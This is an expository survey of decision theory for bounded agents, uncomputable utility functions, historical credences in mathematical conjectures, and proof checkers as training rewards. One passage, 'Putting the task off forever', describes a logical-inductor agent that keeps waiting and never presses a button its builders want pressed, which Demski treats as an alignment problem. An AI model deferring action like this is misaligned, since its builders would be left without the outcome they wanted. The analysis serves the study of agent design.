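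By the same argument, if some option always gives a reward of at least L, and a fast program can identify it, the agent's average reward is at least L in the long run. The agent also learns to value unpredictable options, such as bets on distant digits, at no less than their average reward. These results hold even in problems that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. For example, suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards in advance would always want the option it was not going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option.

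Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its payoff in the current round. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it. Each player is guaranteed only the payoff it could secure with a single fixed move, which here is the payoff from mutual defection.

Many theories of learning instead require an agent to minimize regret, the difference between the best available payoff and the one it receives. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where this lowers the agent's payoff. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking option 2 earns only 1/4 with no regret.

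The theory's guarantees concern long-run averages, so the agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. The theory also gives no odds for Goldbach's conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could in practice determine what odds we should accept. They leave open whether a stronger version could also make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are. The agent also ignores how its present choice affects later ones.

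### Longer plans and self-prediction

An auction can reward planning if the winner can sell the position it reaches. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a market in which programs bid for the right to act. The winner collects any immediate reward and receives the next winner's bid. If a first step earns nothing but leads to a position for which the next program will pay 0.8, a program can profitably bid up to 0.8 to take that step. The idea builds on older market-based learning systems. The paper offers it as a research direction and does not extend the guarantees of Oesterheld and colleagues to longer plans.

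Other researchers have returned to conditional probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about similar agents, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If its prior gives some probability to the true world, including the agent itself, its behavior approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes, which is the original difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

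*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies its construction to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. Under one definition of an action's value, this agent treats its next choice as a cause of what follows, not as evidence about the world. Whether to treat the choice as a cause or as evidence is as unsettled for Self-AIXI as it is for logical inductors.

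### A single irreversible choice

The five-and-ten problem has workable solutions when choices are repeated and losses are bounded. An agent can explore at random, act on its most optimistic surviving model, or auction its decisions. In all three methods, the agent learns from the actions it actually takes, so it must be able to recover from a bad action.

If one option is a button that destroys the world, a hypothesis that recommends pressing it and promises a payoff of 1 will eventually win an auction. Demski would replace forced exploration with experiments that the agent judges worthwhile, so it could leave the button alone if it thought the risk too great. But the agent would never discover its mistake if it wrongly thought a button was dangerous, and it would still press a dangerous button that it wrongly thought was safe. Demski therefore expects that any proof that such an agent learns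 well will have to assume that there are no traps, or at least that the agent is confident there are none.

A designer can sometimes remove the difficulty by specifying each action's payoff. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside because we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. With a fixed table of payoffs, an agent facing a single bet on Antihydra needs only a credence that Antihydra halts to calculate and compare the expected payoffs of its actions, although no theorem about logical inductors shows that its credence on the day it bets is a good one. If the payoff also depends on a copy of the agent or on a program that predicts it, the designer has to decide what would change if the agent chose differently, and there is no agreed theory for doing so.

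## Are goals that cannot be computed usable? The dispute since 2012

For some goals, no program can work out how well a history meets them, even given the complete history as input. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of rational agents should allow such goals, and about what an agent could do with one.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an intelligent agent's goal may be pointless. One example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π forever, a task it can never finish even though it can always calculate the next digit.

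Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally. An agent might want to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself, but that sentence changes whenever the agent's intelligence does. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent five years to check each time.

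One of Armstrong's arguments for the remaining goals is that AIXI works with any utility function a designer gives it. In another, he imagines a simple program that monitors an intelligent one and punishes it for failing to make progress toward the goal. This second argument covers only goals toward which a program can measure progress. It would not work for "light the lamp on infinitely many days", since no finite record counts for or against success.

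Eliezer Yudkowsky added a qualification about difficulty. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond working out which actions would achieve it. If aliens offered us a fortune to achieve some goal, and we could work out how to earn it, an agent that wanted the result for its own sake could do at least as well. We could work out how to make paperclips, but not how to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

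Yudkowsky's example of an extremely intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard program that turns any data into 512 bits that look random. It is easy to run, but nobody could obtain the data on the quantum state or predict which action would produce a 0. As far as the agent can tell, every action has the same chance of success at any moment, about 1 in 10^154.

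A goal can therefore be hopeless even if a program could check it from a full description of the world. Conversely, some goals that no program can evaluate are very easy to achieve.

### A button with no deadline

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) argues against the view that utility must be a computable function of worlds. A world here is an infinite string of bits that describes everything that ever happens. A utility function is computable if a program can read the string and output the utility to within any tolerance we choose. Computability seems a natural requirement, because a program that makes decisions has to be able to use its utility function.

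Demski's counterexample is a button that pays 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string with a 0 for each day before the agent presses the button and a 1 for the day it does. No program can compute the utility of every such string to within a tolerance of 1:

1. Given a string of endless 0s, the program would have to output a number close to −10 and halt. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, say the first million.
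2. Given a million 0s followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and output the same number.
3. The correct utility of the second string is 10, so the program would be wrong.

By the same reasoning, every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that any history has nearly the same utility as every history that agrees with it for long enough. The button breaks this rule only for the history in which the agent never presses it.

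But an agent can achieve the goal by pressing the button today. A less strict requirement, that utility be limit-computable, would allow this goal, since a program could output −10 at first and switch to 10 if it reads a 1. It would still exclude the goal of pressing a button on infinitely many days.

### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Demski prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's approach, in which an agent assigns credences and utilities directly to propositions, such as "I will press the button this week". The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". It never has to evaluate a complete world, and there may be none, because it may always be possible to add detail to a description.

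The utilities of different propositions have to fit together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the usual theory, this follows from averaging the utilities of worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker make it a basic requirement instead, so the agent can start with the utilities of propositions.

For example, an agent might have a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 that it will do so on day 2, and so on. As days pass without a press, it revises its expectations:

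| Days without a press | Credence that it never presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 8/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024/1,025 | −9.98 |

These expectations satisfy the formula. At the start, "I press on day 1" has a probability of 1/4 and a utility of 10, while "I do not press on day 1" has a probability of 3/4 and a utility of −3.3. The probability-weighted average of the two utilities is 0.

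Each row takes only a short calculation, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. Pressing the button now is worth 10, which is more than any of these expectations, so the agent would press it on the first day. Demski suggests that a logical inductor could supply the expectations in more realistic cases. The agent would then have an estimate that it keeps revising instead of a utility function.

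### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who also researches the theory of artificial agents, raised several objections in comments on the essay and in a later review. Kosoy doubts that the expectations will usually be computable if the utility function is not. The expectations in the example above were easy to calculate because the agent's credences followed a simple pattern.

In Kosoy's own example, coin tosses choose a program at the start, one bit at a time until the program is complete. On day n, the environment presses the button if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite record, because in n steps a program can read at most n bits. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it to any accuracy we choose. If we knew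 its first N binary digits, we could find out which programs of up to N bits halt:

1. Run all programs side by side. Whenever a program of L bits halts, add 1/2^L to a running total, and stop once the total reaches the number given by the first N digits of Ω.
2. The programs that halt later can add less than 1/2^N altogether. A program of N bits or fewer would add at least that much, so any that are still running will never halt.

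The expected utility here is 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy either. An agent may still be able to make some decisions. Suppose it can sell its right to the payoff for 1. If the programs that have halted so far have a total probability of 0.6, the payoff is worth at least 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2, so the agent should refuse. To be sure it should accept an offer, the agent needs an upper bound on Ω. It can lower that bound by proving that particular programs run forever, but no program can bring the bound arbitrarily close to Ω.

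Kosoy also objected that if a utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. They also give an example with no optimal policy, in which pressing a button for the first time on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more day always gives more utility. Armstrong's claim that AIXI works with any utility function therefore needs a condition such as continuity.

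Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. In Demski's original button example, the best policy is obviously to press the button today. Wyeth and Hutter's example has no best policy, but an agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes. Pressing on day 100 gives 0.99, so an agent willing to lose 0.01 can press then. In reply to Kosoy, Demski similarly suggested that a theory could aim to limit the loss when no policy is best.

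Wyeth and Hutter also ask when a program can approximate expected utility. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. We can treat this as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. If we treat it as ignorance and assume the worst possible continuation, a program can approach the expected utility from below, as long as the utility function is continuous, never negative and itself approximable from below. This result does not cover Demski's button because its utility function is not continuous, even if we add 10 to both payoffs so that neither is negative. If we treat it as death, approximation from below can fail when rewards are negative. They leave utility functions that are harder to compute to future work.

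Kosoy still doubts whether anyone needs such utility functions. She finds discontinuous ones strange and would prefer to understand the computable case first. Demski wants the theory to cover every coherent preference, so that it does not rule out something people care about. But many goals without a deadline have close continuous substitutes, such as pressing the button within 100 days. Demski's case would be stronger with an example of a human preference that has no acceptable substitute of this kind.

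### Putting the task off forever

Demski concedes that if waiting has a real benefit, an agent based on a logical inductor might put a task off forever while still believing that it will eventually act.

We can construct an example with a program p that runs forever, although the agent's axioms cannot prove this. The button pays 20 if the agent presses it after p halts, 10 if it presses it earlier, and −10 if it never does. The inductor's credence that p halts converges to some number strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing prevents that number from being 0.8. Waiting for p to halt then has an expected utility of

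0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14,

while pressing the button now pays only 10. An agent that compares these two plans waits every day and ends up with −10.

As with Antihydra, the agent may become confident, for any given number of steps, that p will not halt within that number, while still believing that p will halt eventually. The latter belief is false, even though the agent has reasoned as well as it can. Demski compares this kind of belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is also consistent with the axioms.

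The people who built the agent would probably not find that reassuring. Demski treats the failure as an alignment problem and asks what kind of feedback could prevent it. If people would look at the waiting agent and tell it to press the button now, it is not doing what they want, whatever it expects. In this example, a deadline would also solve the problem. An agent that had to press the button by day 100 could wait until then in case p halted, and would get at least 10.

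### Payoffs with no upper limit

All the payoffs so far have been bounded. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, the expected utility may not exist, even if a program can compute the utility of every outcome.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives every computable hypothesis about its environment a positive probability, as AIXI does. The agent's probabilities need not be computable, but a program must be able to find a positive lower bound for each of them. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untested action does not converge.

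The proof uses the fact that Busy Beaver numbers outgrow every computable function. Suppose an agent considers hypotheses of the form "pressing this button yields as much utility as the number of steps that machine M runs before it halts". It gives all the n-state machines together a weight of 1/2ⁿ, divided equally among them. The longest-running five-state machine that halts then adds 47,176,870 divided by about 5.3 × 10^14, or less than a millionth, to the expected utility. With six states, the divisor is about 3.8 × 10^18, which is negligible compared with the running time of the longest-running machine known to halt. For larger n, the utilities keep outgrowing the divisors, so the sum has no finite limit.

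The agent does not have to know which machine is the champion, because it gives some weight to every machine. Leaving the button alone does not avoid the problem, because the agent also gives some weight to similar hypotheses about doing nothing. If the payoffs can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, the expected utility is undefined rather than infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from single actions to policies for an agent that keeps interacting with its environment.

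De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utilities converge. Others are to consider fewer hypotheses, or to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Another option is to use an uncomputable utility function. In de Blanc's example, utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's whole sequence of perceptions. This has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. Suppose the ith hypothesis on a list has a weight proportional to 1/2ⁱ. The utility it predicts grows only about as fast as the number of digits in i, because a short program can look up the hypothesis by its number. The weights shrink much faster than the utility grows, so the sum converges.

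A utility function does not have to be computable to give a usable expected utility, since an uncomputable one can have finite expectations. Computability is also not enough, because some computable utility functions have expectations that do not exist.

### When is a goal hollow?

Someone might object that a goal about an unprovable fact is hollow, because the agent's credences about the fact make no difference to what it does. We can test this by comparing two actions, A and B. Let d₁ be how much more A pays than B if the fact is true, and d₀ how much more it pays if the fact is false. With a credence of p in the fact,

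EU(A) − EU(B) = p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀.

| Choice between A and B | d₁ | d₀ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two actions, if the only goal is for a digit of π to be even | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Accept or refuse a free ticket that pays 10 if Antihydra runs forever | 10 | 0 | Accept, at any credence above 0 |
| Pull lever A or lever B, where A pays 10 if a digit is even and B pays 4 | 6 | −4 | A, if the credence is above 0.4 |
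| Keep a ticket that pays 10 if the continuum hypothesis is true, or sell it for 4 | 6 | −4 | Keep, if the credence is above 0.4 |

The objection is right about the first goal, for which both differences are 0. But the agent's actions do affect whether the goal about the quantum state of the universe is achieved. The only reason that goal gives no guidance is that the agent cannot predict the effects of its actions.

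The agent should accept the free ticket whether it thinks Antihydra probably halts or probably runs forever. The goal determines this choice regardless of the agent's exact credence.

The levers and the continuum hypothesis ticket have the same payoffs, so the agent's credence determines its choice in both cases. The agent could calculate the digit, but even if Gödel was right, its only evidence about the continuum hypothesis would be arguments for new axioms.

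If nothing the agent could learn bears on the hypothesis, the agent's credence in it will stay at its starting value. The designer could then replace the ticket with an ordinary lottery ticket that has the same odds, and the agent would make the same choice. The goal would still affect what the agent does, but only through that arbitrary starting credence.

Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store or process and is unlikely ever to make a difference. Wanting a digit of π to be even is a hollow goal that can never make a difference, so an agent with other goals may have a reason to delete it and would lose nothing by doing so.

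## How good credences in conjectures have been, up to 2026

The estimate that Antihydra almost certainly runs forever treats odd and even numbers like coin tosses. An agent has reason to trust such an estimate if similar ones have been accurate. Logical induction can't settle whether to trust it, because its theorems don't constrain the credence in a single conjecture on a given day. The remaining evidence is how well people and machines have judged unproven statements in the past, and in 2026 AI systems settled enough famous problems to test part of that record.

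### Treating the primes as random

In the 1930s Harald Cramér modeled the primes as if each whole number n were prime with probability 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, independently of the others. Near one million, ln n is about 13.8, and roughly one number in 14 is indeed prime.

The model gives odds for Goldbach's conjecture. There are about N/2 ways to write an even number N as a sum of two whole numbers, and each has a chance of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime. The expected number of prime pairs is therefore

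N / (2(ln N)²).

For N = 1,000,000 this is about 2,620, while the true number is 5,402. The estimate is too low mainly because the model ignores divisibility by 2. An even number minus an odd prime is odd, and an odd number is about twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary number of the same size.

If the expected number of pairs of primes that sum to an even number is m, the chance that there are none is about e^(−m). Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no counterexample. Just above that limit, m is about 1.1 × 10^15, so the next even number has about a 1 in 10^(4.7 × 10^14) chance of being a counterexample. The expected number of counterexamples among all larger even numbers is only about 2,000 times that, which is still practically zero, so almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the model is right.

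Some doubt is justified, because Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that one of the model's predictions is false. Under the model, the interval from x to x + (ln x)³ should contain about (ln x)² primes, and the ratio of the actual number to this prediction should approach 1 as x grows. Instead, for some arbitrarily large x the interval contains too many primes by a fixed percentage, and for others too few. The cause is again divisibility by small primes. An error of this kind hardly affects Goldbach's conjecture, which needs only one pair of primes where the model predicts 10^15, but it could decide a bet on the number of primes in a particular interval.

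### The Mertens conjecture

In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a particular sum over the whole numbers up to x stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1. The sum includes only numbers that are not divisible by any square larger than 1. It adds 1 for each product of an even number of primes, counting the number 1 as a product of none, and subtracts 1 for each product of an odd number. For x = 10, the sum is −1.

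In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the Mertens conjecture false by showing that the total exceeds 1.06√x for some x, though they didn't find a specific one. Calculations up to 10^16 all agree with the conjecture, and from x = 200 to the end of that range the total stays within 0.6√x of zero.

The total, divided by √x, behaves like a sum of many waves. It becomes large only when enough of them peak together, which may not happen until x is astronomically large. These calculations were therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, since they would probably have found no counterexample even if it were false. Checks of Goldbach's conjecture are stronger evidence. The model predicts few prime pairs for small numbers and more and more for larger ones, so a counterexample, if there were one, would most likely have appeared early.

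If each addition or subtraction were decided by a coin toss, the total would be outside Mertens's limits at about one in five large values of x. A reasoner who used this model would have correctly concluded that the conjecture was false, but would have expected it to fail much too early.

### Presuming independence

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, mentions a similar argument for Fermat's last theorem, which Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never an nth power if a, b and n are whole numbers, a and b are at least 1, and n is at least 3. A simple version of the estimate goes as follows:

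1. Let b be the larger of the two numbers. Near bⁿ, consecutive nth powers are about n × bⁿ⁻¹ apart, so aⁿ + bⁿ has a chance of about 1/(n × bⁿ⁻¹) of being one.
2. There are b choices for a, so each b contributes about 1/(n × bⁿ⁻²) expected solutions.
3. For all exponents from 4 up and all b from 1,000 up, the contributions add up to about 0.00025.

For cubes, each b contributes 1/(3b) to the expected number of solutions, and the sum over all b is infinite. The estimate therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, four or five of them with b up to a million. There are none, as Leonhard Euler argued in the 18th century. The estimate treats the sums of two cubes as if they were scattered at random among the other numbers, and only an algebraic argument shows that they are not.

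Mathematicians decide case by case when to trust such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks whether a general procedure could decide this. Its proposed heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return an estimate. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument showed they were related, so Euler's argument should bring the estimate for cubes down to zero.

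It is hard to accept the valid uses of this presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have and report that no existing candidate has them all. One simple version, which they describe in an appendix, proved inadequate. They suggest Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, as a test case.

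Later work has mostly refined the requirements. Neyman's thesis examines two of them for circuits, including that the estimator must respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already had showed that its estimates of some kind were 10% too low on average, it should have raised them. An estimator could meet this requirement and still be wrong about cubes if it had not been given the relevant argument.

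### Polls and forecasts

Gasarch (2002) asked 100 people, mostly theoretical computer scientists, whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. According to *Guess Which Way?* (2024), 61% believed that P and NP were different. When Gasarch repeated the poll with 152 respondents in 2012, the share was 83%. Accounts of the 2019 poll of 124 people differ, giving the share as either about 80% or 88%. Among respondents who had thought about the problem a lot, the reported share was 99%.

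These shares measure how many respondents gave each answer, not their credences. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6 that P and NP differ, all of them would give the same answer and the share would be 100%. No one can score the answers yet because P versus NP is still open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's October 2026 results in theoretical computer science and related fields, does not include a solution.

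The respondents' predictions about timing are easier to score. In 2002, 79 respondents said when they expected an answer, and the 17 who expected it before 2020 were wrong.

Forecasters predicted the truth of the Riemann hypothesis better than the date of its proof. The hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the primes are spaced, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 63 forecasters gave a 92% chance that it would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100. A separate Metaculus forecast, made before the 2026 results, expected a solution in December 2059. The proof came on 20 November 2026, 33 years earlier. The 92% credence favored the correct answer, but one outcome can't show whether it was better calibrated than 70% or 99%.

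### What the 2026 results show about expectations

In mid-2025 the best AI systems matched the world's top high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). By late 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in research mathematics, alone or with people, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

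The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest. It classes 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. This share suggests a well-known conjecture is more likely to be true than false. But it is only a rough guide, because some disproofs, like that of the Mertens conjecture, give no explicit counterexample, and some open problems have no expected answer.

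Several results went against what specialists expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could perform any operation on its quantum bits efficiently if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to this question, called the unitary synthesis problem, to be no, but it is yes (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, but OpenAI's model found a slightly faster method.

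Erdős was also wrong about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture in May. A counterexample followed in July to the Jacobian conjecture, which Tao (2026) calls "notorious" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture was that a map given by polynomials can be reversed by polynomials whenever a quantity called its Jacobian is a nonzero constant.

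One result confirmed that L = BPL, meaning that random choices do not extend what programs with very little memory can do. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted this. The Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, also turned out to be true, although many specialists had doubted it.

Someone can be surprised by a result even if their credence in it was good. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one October result had seemed "complete science fiction". The result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who believed the hypothesis already believed it, but proving it had seemed impossible. In the same collection, Xiaolei Wu calls the failure of the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, in topology, "not so surprising, perhaps". Such remarks are weak evidence of earlier credences because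 people made them after learning the answer.

### Settled problems are not a random sample

Less famous conjectures may be false much more often. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent mathematics papers to three GPT models in turn, each of which tried only those that the previous one had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. If all of these are correct, between 27.5% and 65% of the conjectures are true, depending on how many of the remaining 75 are.

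No expert checked the solutions, although 84% passed a review by another copy of the model. Some counterexamples also depended on careless wording. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. A bettor should therefore ask whether a bet concerns the conjecture as written or as intended.

The first model proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs, while the last and strongest proposed 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. Conjectures with a simple counterexample tend to be settled first, which can make good credences look bad. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in each of 100 conjectures, and 80 of them are true. A year's work settles 10% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, which is eight of each. Only half of the settled conjectures were true, so the reasoner looks overconfident. Of the 84 still open, 72 are true, so the reasoner should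 raise its credence in each to about 0.86.

The choice of problems also affects how often machines succeed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) points out that impressive results don't show how often they occur among problems of interest. OpenAI's 372 came from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) found that language models with a budget of $50 per attempt resolved 147 (30%) of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Most of those conjectures had probably received little attention.

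### How well language models judge their own chances

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty statements.

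On the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time about 0.09.

The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

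Such overconfidence would lead an agent to compute when it should act. In the earlier lever example, where a round of computing cost 5 and an answer was worth 20, the break-even chance of success was 0.25. With those payoffs, and one attempt per conjecture, the model's figures give these values:

| Stated chance | Problems | Resolved | Value at the average stated chance | Value at the observed rate |
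|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5.5 | −4.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 7.4 | −3.9 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 9.5 | −1.5 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 13.0 | −5.0 |

An agent that trusted the stated chances would attempt all 87 problems, while one that corrected them using this record would attempt only the eight in the 80–89% group. However, eight problems are too few to establish a success rate. Some of the problems also had linked solutions, so the nine successes are not independent evidence.

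The study measured whether the model could prove or refute a conjecture. A model could be very bad at that and still have good credences about which conjectures are true. There seems to be no comparable study of credences in statements that were still unproven when the model was asked.

Such a study would be easy to start with *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which contains 68 conjectures that had no known proof in August 2026 and accepts a proof of either a conjecture or its negation. Researchers could record a model's credence in each conjecture now and score it once the conjecture is proved or refuted. They would also have to report the unsettled conjectures, since the first results may include a disproportionate number of refutations.

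## Proof checkers as reward signals for open problems, 2020 to 2026

A designer can reward an agent for formally proving a conjecture without knowing in advance whether it is true, because a proof checker such as Lean can recognize a valid proof of a theorem that nobody knew before. Rewarding the agent for correctly stating whether the conjecture is true would require the designer to know the answer already or wait until someone settles it. Researchers have trained AI systems on feedback from proof checkers since 2020. In 2026, proof checkers also became the main evidence for some results whose proofs no person had read in full.

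### From a conjecture to a score

The designer writes the conjecture as a formal statement S, and the agent submits a text P as a candidate proof. The simplest reward is

R(S, P) = 1 if the checker accepts P as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise.

When a proof checker supplies the reward, a valid formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture scores 1, even if nobody can follow it. A persuasive essay in favor of the conjecture scores 0, as does a formal proof with one invalid step among a million.

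A human referee may need months to judge a long proof, which is far too slow for a system that learns from millions of attempts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls Lean attractive for reinforcement learning because a program can verify every proof. The system also needs statements to work on, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects open conjectures in Lean form, according to Lean's own timeline. The Lean website also hosts a public leaderboard that checks submitted proofs automatically, though most of its problems have known solutions.

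### Training from GPT-f to AlphaProof

Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described an early system, GPT-f, in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). They trained a language model on proofs from the library of Metamath, a proof checker. Given a goal, GPT-f proposed steps that might reduce it to simpler goals. The checker discarded invalid steps, and a search program pursued the most promising of the others until nothing was left to prove. GPT-f proved about 56% of the theorems held back for testing, while the best earlier system proved about 21%. Polu and Sutskever also used the results of past searches to train the model to estimate how likely it was to prove a given goal.

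Polu, Han and colleagues extended this in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), this time using Lean. They alternated between searching for proofs and training the model on the proofs it found, a method called expert iteration. It needs a supply of statements but no human proofs of them. For the same amount of computing, it worked much better than searching alone. The statements had to vary in difficulty so that the model could learn from easy ones before it reached harder ones.

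Without easier statements, the model may have nothing to learn from. Suppose it has a one in ten million chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt. After a million attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If none has succeeded, every attempt has scored 0, so training has no success to reinforce and the next attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked on a much larger scale. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explained in *Nature* in 2025, its training went roughly as follows:

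1. The researchers trained a network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a statement that a system can try to prove.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Each step cost it one point, which favored short proofs.
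4. The researchers trained the network on the results, and AlphaProof tried again.

If AlphaProof still couldn't prove a particular problem, it trained on variants of it. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these, including special cases and generalizations. For Goldbach's conjecture, one variant might be "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes", which a computer can check case by case. Another might be "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of at most four primes", which mathematicians have already proved. These variants can yield rewards when the conjecture itself yields none. If training on them raised the chance of proving the original in one attempt from one in ten million to one in a thousand, a few thousand more attempts would probably be enough to find a proof.

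AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean by hand. It took two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it achieved a silver-medal score.

Olympiad problems have known solutions of a page or two, but nobody knows whether learning to prove variants of an open conjecture will ever help prove the conjecture itself. A system could prove thousands of special cases of Goldbach's conjecture without getting any closer to a general proof.

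### What an accepted proof measures

An accepted proof shows that a formal statement is provable from the checker's axioms, which, as the two agents betting on the consistency of PA showed, is a different goal from truth. The designer can also offer a reward for a proof of "not S". If the axioms are consistent, there are three possibilities:

| Status of S | Search for a proof of S | Search for a proof of "not S" |
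|---|---|---|
| Provable | Can succeed | Never succeeds |
| Refutable | Never succeeds | Can succeed |
| Independent | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |

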